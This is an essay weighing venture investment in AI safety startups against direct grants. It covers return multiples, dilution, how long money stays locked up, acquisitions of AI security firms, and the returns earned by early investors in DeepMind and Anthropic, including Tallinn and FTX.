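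With this correction, the estimated mean falls to 59% a year before fees, which is still too high to plan on. Compounded over eight years, it would return 41x, while funds formed in 1996, an exceptionally good year, returned a little over 6x in the data of Harris and colleagues. The high mean comes from the small chance of a huge gain. Cochrane's average logarithmic return, a better guide to how a typical investment does, was 15% a year, compared with 15.9% for the S&P 500 over the same period.

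Dilution causes another error. In the seed round example, the company's value rose tenfold while the donor's stake grew only 6.4 times, to $6.4 million. Calculating returns from headline valuations therefore overstates them unless the data include every later round. Cochrane's database was missing all of Yahoo's rounds after the first, which inflated the measured return on one of the great venture successes.

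Headline valuations can also overstate what a startup is worth. Investors calculate them by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, but the newest shares often carry better terms than the older ones. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, looked up the legal terms of 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. In 30% of them, recent investors had the right to get their money back before everyone else, and in 15% they had a guaranteed return if the company went public.

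After allowing for such terms, the reported valuations were on average 48% too high. Common shares, which founders and employees usually hold, have none of these protections, and Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that they were overvalued by 56%. Almost half of the companies turned out to be worth less than $1 billion. If the donor's $6.4 million stake were overvalued by as much as the common shares, it would be worth $4.1 million. Her preferred shares give her some protection, so the stake's true value is probably between those two figures.

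Even when a fund's valuation is fair, its investors may have received little of that value in cash. The median 2017 fund on AngelList was worth nearly four times its investors' money at its peak in early 2022, and has lost about a quarter of that value since. *Fund Benchmarks* (Othman, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the 2017 fund had paid out 0.34 times its investors' money, and the median 2019 fund 0.15 times. Carta, a company that keeps ownership records for startups and funds, has similar figures from 2,775 funds. Fewer than 20% of the funds from 2017 and 2018 have returned investors' original money in cash (Walker and Dowd, 2026, *VC Fund Performance*).

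When a fund or a founder quotes a multiple, a donor should therefore ask how much of it investors have actually received.

### Which safety startups have paid their investors?

There is no dataset of returns from AI safety startups. The nearest thing to a record is a short list of AI security companies that larger firms have bought since 2024:

- Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, five years after its founding.
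- Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025, three years after its founding.
- Check Point bought Lakera in 2025, four years after its founding.
- F5 bought CalypsoAI in 2025, seven years after its founding.
- OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, which was about two years old.

All five sell ways to test AI systems for weaknesses or to protect them from attack. F5 announced a price of $180 million. Palo Alto Networks reportedly paid around $650 million for Protect AI, which had raised about $108 million. Protect AI's investors as a group therefore got at most about six times their money, and less in practice because founders and employees owned part of the company. The earliest investors, who paid the lowest price, will have done better than that.

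As a rough estimate, if the donor in the seed round example had bought in at $15 million and later rounds had diluted her by the same amount, a sale for $180 million would have returned 7.7x and one for $650 million about 28x. To return 100x on the same terms, a company would have to sell for $2.3 billion. The two smaller sales would help a portfolio a lot, but the arithmetic above relied on larger returns.

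The list also has survivorship bias, since it includes only companies that found a buyer. An average return would have to include the AI security startups that closed or are still looking for customers, and nobody seems to have counted those.

Research companies should not be counted among the startups that have returned money until they pay their investors. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, and in February 2026 they valued Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, at $1.25 billion. Funding rounds like these put money into the company and usually pay nothing to earlier shareholders. Anthropic is so much larger than the other research companies that its results are a poor guide to how a typical safety startup will do.

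### Will safety startups do better than average?

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, thinks AI safety startups can do well. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he compares AI safety with cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that grew because companies could not do business online without it. If firms use AI agents throughout their operations, they will need to monitor, test and insure those agents. Ralston's Safe AI Fund has backed companies on this theory, including Lucid Computing, which verifies where an AI computation takes place, and the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents.

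The recent sales support part of this argument, because they show that big security firms would rather buy such products than wait to build them. But Ralston offers no figures on returns, and runs a fund that profits if investors agree. Growing demand doesn't guarantee high returns, because investors can see the growth and pay more for the shares. Harris and colleagues found that venture funds did worse if they started when a lot of money was flowing into venture capital.

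Something like this may be happening at the expensive end of the seed market. Walker (2026) reports in *The Hottest Part of Seed Is a Great Way to Lose Money* that the top 5% of seed rounds had a median valuation of $174 million in early 2026, up from $62 million a year before. A donor who invests at $174 million and has the same dilution as in the example needs the company to sell for about $272 million to get her money back. She would have lost money at the price F5 paid for CalypsoAI, unless her preferred shares let her reclaim her investment first.

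Safety startups may also earn less than other startups. Companies that test AI systems have few possible customers, and the AI developers among them may prefer to do the testing themselves. An early sale to a larger firm brings the money back sooner but ends any chance of a 100x return. Founders who take the mission seriously may refuse profitable work, such as helping a developer release a more dangerous model faster.

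The alternative is to sell whatever customers want, and the companies that do this best may do the least about the severe risks. Ralston similarly concedes that dangers such as misaligned systems are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". A higher multiple may therefore come with a lower direct effect, and the donor can't assume that one startup will have both the multiple of a company like Protect AI and the direct effect of a company that studies alignment.

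## How long is the money locked up?

A 3x return that takes ten years is worth much less to the donor than one that takes four. American startups that were acquired in 2025 had typically raised their first venture round about five years earlier, and those that went public had typically raised theirs about eight years earlier. Many others are still private after a decade.

### Sales, listings and failures

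The *2026 Yearbook* of NVCA, the trade association for American venture investors, reports a median wait of 5.08 years for a sale and 7.85 years for a listing, the longest on record. Sales were far more common, with 1,396 acquisitions against 49 listings. But the 49 listed companies were worth $105 billion, nearly as much as the $109 billion total of disclosed acquisition prices. Six in seven buyers disclosed no price, though most of those sales were probably small. So the typical exit is a sale after about five years, but roughly half the value comes from a few companies that take about eight.

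The medians leave out companies that are still waiting to exit, so they understate the wait an investor should expect. NVCA calculates that the 859 American unicorns at the end of 2025 would need 17.5 years to go public at 49 listings a year. *The VC Convergence Era* (Huang, 2026) puts the median time to exit for unicorns worldwide at 9.2 years in 2025, up from 6.1 in 2016. The median company that raised a Series D, a late funding round, in 2025 was about eight years old and might need another two to five years to exit, according to *Startups take forever* (Walker, 2026).

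Failures often come sooner. SaaStr's *What are the odds you get acquired within 5 years* cites Carta data showing that half of seed-stage startups had shut down by their fifth year. About 5% had been acquired by then, and almost none had gone public. SaaStr guesses that only 1% to 1.5% had sold at a good price.

But startups that raise a second round can take a long time to fail, so a donor's money can be tied up for most of a decade in a company that looks sound and then be lost. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, found that companies closing in 2025 after a Series A (usually the first big round after the seed) were seven years old on average, and those that had raised later rounds were closer to ten.

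Failed startups return no money, so how long the returned money is locked up depends only on how long the successful ones take to pay out. The eight years assumed so far is about right for a company that goes public, but too long for one that is acquired at the usual age.

Some AI companies have found buyers much sooner. PitchBook-NVCA's *Q2 2026 Venture Monitor* (2026) records SpaceX's announced $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a four-year-old coding startup. The five AI security companies in the previous section found buyers two to seven years after their founding. These are all successes, however, and nobody knows how long investors in other startups of the same generation will have to wait.

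### Why the multiple alone misleads

If an investment returns a multiple M after n years, its yearly return is M^(1/n) − 1. The table applies this formula to a 3x return. The last column uses the same assumptions as before: a safety dollar loses 14.0% of its value each year, there is no tax and no direct effect, and the donor gives everything away.

| Years until the cash arrives | Yearly return | Good done, if a grant today does 1 |
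|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.6% | 1.64 |
| 5 | 24.6% | 1.41 |
| 8 | 14.7% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 11.6% | 0.67 |
| 12 | 9.6% | 0.49 |

On these assumptions, a 3x return beats a grant only if the cash arrives within about 7.3 years. The median time to a sale is well under that limit, but the median time to a listing is slightly over it. After ten years, the donor would need a 4.5x return to match the grant.

A portfolio pays out at several dates, and the biggest payments may come last. Suppose half of a 3x return arrives after five years, from sales, and half after eight, from listings. The total is then worth 1.16, or 0.95 if the listings take twelve years instead. Most exits are sales, so the typical wait is five years even when half the money comes from listings. A donor who applied that wait to the whole return would value it at 1.41.

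### Venture funds and paper gains

A venture fund normally lasts ten years. The managers collect investors' money in stages, buy most of their shares in the first few years and spend the remaining years trying to sell them. If the fund still holds companies at the end, they can usually extend it by a year or two. Many funds need the extension. If a fund in its fourth year invests in a startup that takes the median 7.85 years to list, the fund will be almost twelve years old when the startup lists. Carta's *VC-Backed Founders Are Signing Up for a Decade or More* calls it "optimistic to slightly delusional" for seed investors to plan on finishing in ten years.

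If the fund's term runs out, the managers may move their best companies into a continuation vehicle, a new fund that they also run. Investors in the old fund can take cash or exchange their stake for one in the new fund. The managers then act for both the buyer and the seller, so a donor who takes the cash should check how they set the price.

Until an exit, most of a fund's gains are only on paper. Investors measure cash returns separately, using distributions to paid-in capital (DPI), which is the money received divided by the money put in.

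Venture funds have returned little cash to investors for several years. In late 2025, funds at least five years old were paying out 12.0% of their reported value a year, below the long-run average of 17.8%, according to NVCA. From 2022 to 2024, investors put $322 billion more into American venture funds than they got back. Even counting paper gains, the median North American fund started since 2019 has earned a single-digit yearly return, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Q1 2026 Venture Monitor* (2026).

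After a drought, exits reached a record $2.2 trillion in the first half of 2026. However, SpaceX's listing accounted for $1.7 trillion of that, and most funds don't own SpaceX shares.

### Ways to get money out early

The donor can try to sell her shares to another investor before the exit, in what is called a secondary sale. Investors sold about $106 billion of venture holdings this way in 2025, roughly equal to the value of that year's listings. Very little of this trading helps someone who holds shares in a small safety startup. On Hiive, a marketplace for private shares, 20 companies accounted for 86.4% of the trading at the end of 2025, and some of the others may have had no buyers.

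Buyers of less popular companies usually want a discount, because they will have to wait for the exit too. Small startups trade too rarely to give a dependable figure for the typical discount, but unicorns offer some comparison. According to NVCA, two thirds of the unicorns that listed in 2025 did so below their last private valuation, and the median listing price was 10% below it. If headline valuations are 48% too high on average, as Gornall and Strebulaev estimated for unicorns, a fair price is about a third below the headline, so an offer of a third less than the donor's paper value may be fair.

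Whether she should accept depends on how fast she expects the shares to grow. With safety dollars losing 14.0% of their value a year, a 30% discount loses her as much value as waiting 2.4 years at a flat share price. But if the shares grow by 14.7% a year, waiting loses her only about 1.3% a year, and she should turn the offer down.

If the startup is doing well, she can also sell part of her stake when it raises money, provided new investors want more shares than the company wants to issue. In the seed round example, her shares were worth $6.4 million at the third round, which would come about three and a half years after the seed round, going by Carta's medians. If she sold a quarter of her stake at the full price, she would have $1.6 million to grant and would still own the other three quarters. On the same assumptions, granting that $1.6 million would do almost as much good as granting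 her original $1 million at the start.

The company can often stop the donor from selling her shares to an outsider. Many startups' rules let the board refuse a transfer, or give the company and its other investors a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. The donor gets the same price whoever buys, but outsiders have less reason to make an offer if they may lose the deal after weeks of work, so she should read these rules before she invests.

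A tender offer avoids the problem because the company itself arranges for a group of shareholders to sell at a set price. But the company also decides who may sell and how much. TechBriefly's *Anthropic initiates $6 billion share sale at $350 billion valuation* (2026) describes a tender offer worth up to $6 billion that Anthropic began in February 2026. It was for current and former employees, so an outside investor could not have used it to sell.

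The employees sold without a discount, since the $350 billion valuation matched that of Anthropic's funding round the same month. GIC (2026), the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that helped lead the round, put the valuation at $380 billion including $30 billion of new money. But three months later, new investors valued the company at $900 billion before their own money went in, so a share sold in February would have been worth about 2.4 times as much on paper.

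Borrowing against the shares lets the donor keep any future gain, but lenders usually advance only a small part of the paper value, and the company may have to agree. Suppose she borrows $1 million against her $6.4 million stake at a hypothetical 12% a year. After four years she owes $1.57 million. If the startup has failed by then, she has to repay the loan from other money, unless its terms let the lender claim only the shares. Lenders charge much more for loans like that and may also want part of the profit.

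Finally, she can give the shares to a charity. She avoids selling at a discount and may save tax, but the charity can't pay salaries with unlisted shares, so it has to wait for the cash instead. The company may be able to block a gift as well as a sale.

### After the exit

When a company lists its shares, existing holders usually have to sign a lock-up agreement with the banks that run the listing, promising not to sell for about six months. Without it, they might all sell in the first week and push the price down. Some companies release the shares in stages instead. Anthropic is doing this over about a year after its November 2026 listing, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

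An extra six months at the end of eight years modestly lowers the worth of a 3x return, from 0.90 to 0.83. The greater danger is that the share price falls while the donor can't sell. Shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, opened at $385 when it listed in 2026, more than double the offering price. PitchBook-NVCA reports that the shares had fallen below the offering price by the summer, so anyone locked in lost more than half the opening value. Of the ten largest American technology listings before those of Cerebras and SpaceX, only three gained value in their first year.

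Investors can also wait a while for their money after a company is sold. The buyer often holds back part of the price for a year or more in case it discovers problems with the company. The buyer may also pay in its own shares, as SpaceX is doing for Cursor.

### The cost of losing flexibility

A donor with money in the bank can respond when a better opportunity or an emergency appears. In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, and its charitable fund could no longer pay grants that it had promised, including some for AI safety. Organisations needed replacement money quickly, but a donor whose money was in startups would probably have had none to offer. The value of American venture exits fell that year from $865 billion to $152 billion, so her money would have been hardest to get out when other donors were also short.

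Suppose the donor keeps $1 million in cash for three years. On the earlier assumptions, an ordinary safety grant will then do 0.64 times as much good per dollar as one today. There is also a 20% chance that an exceptional opportunity will have come up, where a dollar does 3 times as much good as an ordinary grant today. On average, her cash will do 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 1.11 times as much good as an ordinary grant today, even if it earns no interest. For shares that triple in eight years and have no direct effect, the figure is 0.90.

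The answer depends on how often such opportunities come up. If the chance is 10% instead of 20%, the cash is worth 0.87, and the shares are slightly better. The calculation also assumes that the donor would recognise an exceptional opportunity and that other donors would not fund it first. If they would, her flexibility is worth much less.

A grant is even harder to reverse than an investment, so none of this favours granting the money now, but a grant at least starts doing good immediately. If an investor buys shares in a startup with little direct effect, she has to wait and can't change her mind in the meantime. Her reasons for investing may no longer hold by the time she can sell, especially if transformative AI arrives before the exit.

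She can limit the damage by investing only part of her money. If she puts $500,000 into startups and keeps $500,000 in cash, she can still rescue a good organisation that has three months of salaries left, without having to sell her shares at a bad price.

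## What did safety-minded investors in DeepMind and Anthropic get back?

DeepMind and Anthropic are the best-known AI companies with early investors who were worried about AI. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, a share from its first large funding round was worth about 324 times its purchase price. But most early holders may have to wait until May 2027 to sell, and the proceeds of the one large sale on the public record went to creditors of FTX, the bankrupt crypto exchange. DeepMind's investors got their money in 2014, but there is no public record of how much went to Jaan Tallinn, the safety donor among them.

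### DeepMind

Tallinn's fortune came from the sale of Skype in 2009. In March of that year he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity. Semafor reports that Tallinn had been a sceptic until then. Through MIRI he met many leading AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

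DeepMind started in London in 2010. Tallinn became an early investor and joined its board, hoping to steer the technology towards safety. Elon Musk also invested, and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on AI rather than make money.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for an undisclosed price, which press reports put at between $400 million and about $650 million. Each 1% of DeepMind was therefore worth roughly $4 million to $6.5 million, ignoring any special rights attached to particular shares. Neither Tallinn's percentage nor the amount he paid is public, so outsiders can't calculate his return multiple.

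DeepMind's first investors probably earned enough to beat a grant on the assumptions used so far. No investor waited more than about four years. If money for safety does 14.0% less good with each year of delay, it does 55% as much good after four years, so a return of 1.8x would match a grant, provided that the investor gives everything away and pays no tax. The first investors would have earned less than that from a $400 million sale only if they had valued DeepMind at more than about $220 million when they bought, or $110 million if dilution later halved their stake. Investors rarely value a new company with no product that highly.

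Tallinn's DeepMind proceeds are harder to trace because they went into the same fortune as his Skype money. He later invested in many more startups, so the DeepMind money may have helped pay for his Anthropic shares. That would be a clear example of recycling, but no public record separates the two sources of money.

The sale also ended any say he had as a shareholder. Google later merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI lab. Investors who buy shares partly for influence usually lose that influence when they sell.

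### Why Tallinn invested in Anthropic

Tallinn had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI, where Amodei worked, but he never put money into OpenAI. During the pandemic he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, and contacted him immediately. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it wasn't focused enough on safety.

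In May 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures.

At the time, Tallinn thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also worried that it was "proliferation", because another competitor could make everyone move faster. He discussed this with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Someone else he knew declined to invest, largely because buying the shares would signal approval of the company. Tallinn shared that worry but invested anyway. He didn't take a board seat, and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy.

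A critic later told Tallinn that the AI safety community should have coordinated to keep another AI developer from getting started, and that investors find it socially harder to criticise a company they have backed. Tallinn replied that Anthropic would have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better valuation. He conceded that investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, but he wasn't sure. As he understood it, the founders simply did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their plans.

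This is plausible, though Tallinn has an interest in believing it. The founders were prominent researchers, and less than a year later they raised several times as much from other people. If he is right, his money had almost no direct effect and mainly changed who owned the shares.

The case for Tallinn's investing then depends on what he does with the returns. He describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, which is a form of mission hedging. He gives more when he is richer, and he thinks his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares do best.

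### What happened to a Series A share

Anthropic's Series A investors paid $2.5656 per share, according to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), which takes its share prices from corporate filings. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic split each share into ten, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). The Series A investors therefore paid the equivalent of 25.66 cents for each of today's shares, which is the figure to compare with the listing price.

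The table shows the price of one of those shares in the later rounds. The prices after Series B, and the company values before the listing, come from *Anthropic IPO*, a page by Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares. Where a round had several share prices, the table uses the highest.

| Date | Price per share after the split | Value of the company | Series A multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, Series A | $0.26 | $0.6B | 1x |
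| April 2022, Series B | $1.12 | $4.0B | 4.4x |
| Early 2024, Series D | $3.00 | $18.4B | 12x |
| March 2025, Series E | $5.61 | $61.5B | 22x |
| September 2025, Series F | $14.10 | $183B | 55x |
| February 2026, Series G | $25.91 | $380B | 101x |
| May 2026, Series H | $58.90 | $965B | 230x |
| November 2026, listing | $83.00 | about $1,500B | 324x |

A 324x return over five and a half years is nearly 190% a year. A donor who put $1 million into the Series A would have shares worth $324 million at the listing price, before tax. The same sum in the Series B would be worth $74 million.

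Most of the gain came late. After almost four years the investment had returned 22x on paper, which is excellent but not unheard of. The price then rose almost fifteenfold in 20 months. An early investor who had sold in March 2025 to fund urgent grants would have given up more than 90% of the stake's value at listing.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed at $97.17 that day, and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. At those prices, Series A shares were worth 435, 379 and 342 times their purchase price. Investors who have not yet sold may end up with a different return.

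Reports also differ on the company's total value. At the listing price, it was about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts both existing shares and those that employees and others can still claim. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, puts it at $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day, although the share price was higher by then. The lower figure apparently leaves out the unclaimed shares. The Series A multiple is the same either way, because it depends only on the share price.

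### How much dilution cost

Anthropic's value rose about 2,400-fold, from $623 million to about $1.5 trillion. The Series A shares rose only 324-fold because the company issued many new shares after that round. The Series A investors bought 20% of Anthropic. If none of them had sold, they would own about 2.7% at the listing, worth roughly $40 billion.

They would therefore have kept 13% of their original percentage, compared with 64% for the donor in the seed round example after two later rounds. Calculating the Series A return from the company's headline valuations would give a figure more than seven times too high.

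Only part of this dilution came from outside investors who paid the full price. Cameron reports that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and other awards covering over 1.1 billion shares. Together these amount to about 16% of the fully diluted company. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5%, into a fund for charitable giving.

Some investors got their Anthropic shares very cheaply. Most buyers in the May 2026 Series H paid $58.90 a share, but Forge Global also lists about 1.6 billion shares at an average of $3.37, after adjusting for the split. These buyers were most likely converting earlier loans at prices Anthropic had agreed to years before. They got 9% of the company for about $5.5 billion, which would have bought about half a percent at the full price.

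A 2.7% stake in Anthropic was still worth far more to the early investors than a 20% stake would have been if the company couldn't pay for the enormous amounts of computing power it needed.

### When the investors can sell

Before the listing, an outside investor had few ways to sell. Notice.co reported in 2024 that Anthropic did not allow direct transfers of its shares. Buyers could get exposure only indirectly, for example through an investment vehicle that already held shares. Forge Global says Anthropic would treat any sale without its approval as void. The tender offer of February 2026 was for current and former employees.

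Some early investors may have received cash at the listing itself. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing shareholders would sell some of the shares on offer and keep the proceeds. But Canelakes reports that most holders face a lock-up until 17 May 2027, 180 days after the prospectus of 18 November, although it could end sooner, once Anthropic has published its first-quarter results. The co-founders have to wait up to a year to sell some of their shares.

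An investor in Anthropic's Series A who sells in May 2027 will have waited six years. That is a year longer than American startups typically take to be acquired, and almost two years less than they typically take to go public.

The share price could fall a long way before then, which would hurt late investors much more than early ones. If it dropped to $20, a Series H investor who had paid $58.90 a share would lose two thirds of their money, while a Series A investor would still have 78 times the original investment. But the drop from $83 to $20 would cut the amount that the donor with $1 million in the Series A could give away from $324 million to $78 million.

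### FTX

Anthropic raised $580 million in its April 2022 Series B, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Notice.co and Forge Global both list $981.5 million, but Notice.co says its figure assumes Anthropic sold every share it had authorised.

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried had said he meant to give away most of his fortune, and FTX's charitable fund was already paying for AI safety work. FTX's shares carried no votes, so the investment gave it no formal control over Anthropic.

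When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its Anthropic shares went to the managers of the bankruptcy, who had to raise cash for creditors. They sold about two thirds of the stake in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest in June for $452 million, a total of $1.34 billion. This total matches the share prices. At the Series B price of $11.2261, $500 million buys 44.5 million shares, which are worth $1.34 billion at the Series D price of $30.

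The stake therefore returned 2.7x in cash in about two years, which is very good and very quick for a startup investment. At the listing price, however, the same shares would have been worth $37 billion, almost 28 times what the creditors got for them and 20 times Manifund's estimate of all AI safety funding in 2026.

None of the $1.34 billion was available for grants. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, and the proceeds went towards repaying them and the other creditors. In the donor's test, r was 0, however large M became. A plan to recycle returns therefore depends on the rest of the donor's finances too, because any creditors she has come before her grantees.

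### Tallinn's stake and his grants

The number of Anthropic shares Tallinn owns is not public. *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), an article in Estonia's Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, estimates that Anthropic's IPO raised the value of everything he owns, not just his Anthropic shares, to €15.5 billion.

A rough calculation suggests the estimate is possible. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, €15.5 billion is about $17.8 billion. If all of it were Series A shares at $83 each, they would have cost him $55 million in 2021, or 44% of the round, which is believable for the lead investor. But the newspaper presumably had to guess the size of his stake too, so the calculation can't establish what he owns. If the estimate of his total wealth is right, he probably spent less than $55 million on Series A shares, because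 he also invested in the Series B and has money in cryptocurrency and other startups.

His giving is better documented. His listed grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Manifund puts the fund's total at $35 million for 2025 and $64 million for 2026. His total giving is larger, because about half of it does not appear on the fund's list.

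Tallinn's listed grants grew 2.6-fold between 2022 and 2024. Anthropic's share price rose by a similar amount, 2.7-fold, between the Series B and the Series D, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic funded the increase. He could hardly have sold any shares in those years, and cryptocurrency prices recovered strongly over the same period. Tallinn named liquidity and crypto prices when asked why his grants weren't larger.

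Tallinn's Anthropic shares could still have affected his grants before he sold any, because someone who expects billions in a few years can afford to give away more of his other money now. Tallinn says that his giving rises with his net worth, which is consistent with this. But the size of the effect can't be calculated without knowing what he would have given without the shares. None of his grants up to the listing can be traced to a sale of Anthropic shares.

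The lack of cash limited grantmaking. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several evaluators how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation, then combines their answers to divide up the money. Tallinn points out that this produces no hard cut-off between organisations that get grants and those that don't. Having less cash in a round therefore mostly means smaller grants rather than more rejections, which makes a shortage harder to see from outside.

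With hindsight, the restrictions on selling probably increased how much good his shares can do for AI safety, although they left less money for the organisations that applied to him in 2024. If he had sold some shares at $3.00 in March 2024, he could have granted the money at once. If he instead sells them for $83 in May 2027, he will have almost 28 times as much to give. Selling early would have been better only if the money needed to do the same amount of good rises by more than about 185% a year between those dates. That is possible for a few emergencies, but it is far above the 16.2% in the earlier example.

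His listed grants are also tiny next to the possible returns. At the listing price, Series A shares bought for $198,000 would be worth enough to cover the fund's entire $64 million for 2026. If his stake is anything like the estimates, the success of his policy will depend mostly on how much he gives from 2027 onwards.

### Moskovitz and Macroscopic Ventures

Dustin Moskovitz has reportedly moved Anthropic shares valued at $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. At the listing, those shares would have been worth about $7.4 billion if that valuation used the March 2025 price, or $2.9 billion if it used the September 2025 price. Both figures assume that the vehicle has kept all the shares, and his whole stake may be larger.

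Putting shares into a nonprofit makes it much more likely that the returns will go to charity, because a nonprofit generally can't hand its assets back to the donor. A private investor who plans to donate the returns can change his mind. Even in a nonprofit, the money may go to causes other than AI safety, as most of Coefficient Giving's grants have.

There is also no sign so far that Anthropic money has funded Coefficient's AI grants. Moskovitz's Facebook fortune could probably have paid for all of them. The Anthropic shares may matter more from 2027, when they could add several billion dollars to the money Coefficient has available for grants.

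Macroscopic Ventures is the closest of the three to an organisation built to recycle returns. It is a nonprofit that both invests and makes grants, and it took part in the Series A and the Series B. Nobody there can keep the returns for personal use, so r should be close to 1 for charitable purposes in general. It is lower for AI safety alone, because Macroscopic also supports other causes.

Macroscopic may give $100 million in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2025. At the listing price, Anthropic Series A shares that cost $309,000 would pay for the whole $100 million. Gains on Anthropic may well explain part of the planned increase, since it comes in the year of the listing. But neither the size of Macroscopic's stake nor how much of its money came from Anthropic is public, and it gave the $30 million before there was a public market for the shares.

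### Whether the Series A beat a grant

The Series A easily passes the financial part of the donor's test. If a dollar spent on AI safety does 14.0% less good each year, then by mid-2027, six years after the investment, it does 40% as much good as in 2021. With a 324-fold return, an investor who pays no tax and gives away 80% of the proceeds would do 324 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 104, times as much good as by granting the original sum in 2021.

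The answer holds under far more pessimistic assumptions. If the investors give away only a tenth of the money, and a dollar spent on AI safety does only a tenth as much good as it did in 2021, the result is still 3.2. It falls below 1 if the investors keep nearly everything, or if AI safety funding is almost useless by the time they can spend the money.

The investment could also turn out worse than a grant because of what Anthropic itself has done. The returned money is worth 104 times as much as a grant of the original sum, so the investment loses only if each dollar directly did more than about 103 times as much harm as a granted dollar would have done good. The $124 million paid for the start of a company that now builds some of the world's most capable AI. If Anthropic would not have existed without that money, and if it has noticeably raised the risk of a catastrophe, the harm per dollar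 could be that large. The benefit per dollar could be just as large if Anthropic has made other developers more careful.

If other investors would have put up the money anyway, as Tallinn claims, he deserves little of either the blame or the credit. He says he is unsure whether such investments help or harm overall, and that the question keeps coming up when the Survival and Flourishing Fund discusses its grants. He has tried to imagine a world in which he turned Anthropic down, and doesn't find it obviously better than this one.

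## What do DeepMind and Anthropic show about other safety startups?

Anthropic has shown that investors who worry about AI can earn an enormous return from a company founded on similar concerns. This is weak evidence that the next safety startup will earn similar returns. People discuss DeepMind and Anthropic because they succeeded, and both build frontier AI models, while most safety startups sell tools or tests. The two cases are more useful as examples of downsides that financial returns don't measure, such as the harm a company may do and the pressure on its shareholders to keep quiet about it.

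### The investments nobody discusses

By April 2023 Tallinn had invested in more than 100 startups, but most discussion of his investing concerns DeepMind and Anthropic. PipeSeed, an investor database, lists a few others, including Aerones, a robotics company, and Tenyx, a voice AI company that raised $15 million in its 2022 seed round. It doesn't list their returns. There is no public record of how many of the startups he backed have closed or what the rest have paid out.

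Return data for ordinary startups give a rough idea of how lucky an investor has to be to get a return this large. If the power law fitted to the Norwegian angels' returns still holds at this size, about 1 investment in 460 returns 324x or more. With Correlation Ventures' data, it is about 1 in 2,500. An investor with 100 startups therefore has a 20% chance of owning at least one such winner on the Norwegian figures, and a 4% chance on Correlation's.

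But if ten safety-minded investors had each backed 100 different startups, there would be an 89% chance, on the Norwegian odds, that at least one of them would own a 324x winner. People would then write mostly about that investor.

The return on the whole portfolio also matters to a donor who wants to copy the policy. If an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 startups, and one returns 324x while the others return nothing, the portfolio returns 3.24x. That is close to the 3x assumed in the earlier examples, but reaching it requires one of the best venture investments ever made. Tallinn has presumably done better, because he led Anthropic's round and probably put much more than a hundredth of his money into it.

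Open Philanthropy (2017) gives some indication of which companies a careful donor might have picked in advance. In March 2017 it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best combined top researchers, leading research and an explicit aim of building transformative AI, and it thought a company called Vicarious might be a third.

Google already owned DeepMind, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to sell, and Anthropic was not founded until 2021. Vicarious was therefore the only one of the four in which a donor at the time could have hoped to buy startup equity. It did only research for most of its history and then tried robotics. One of its board members later recalled that the small revenue from robotics made investors value it less.

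Even then, most donors could not have bought Anthropic's shares. Anthropic invited a number of people from AI safety circles to join its first round, so knowing the founders helped. A donor who hears about safety startups only once they are raising money publicly will choose from a different and probably worse set of companies.

### A different kind of company

The donor in the seed round example, who bought in at a $15 million valuation, would need the company to sell for about $7.6 billion to get a 324x return. That is nearly twelve times the reported price of Protect AI, the highest known price among the AI security companies listed earlier.

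A company that sells safety tools will find it hard to grow that large. Anthropic sells AI that can do many kinds of work, while a monitoring company sells an add-on to people who already use AI. If firms spend $2 on monitoring and testing for every $100 they spend on AI itself, the whole market for safety tools is one fiftieth the size of the market for AI.

One advantage of tool companies for early investors is that they need much less capital. Anthropic raised $26 billion in a separate private sale of shares on top of its record listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A toolmaker can often manage with a few modest rounds, which dilute its first investors less. On the terms in the seed round example, a sale for $234 million is enough to return 10x.

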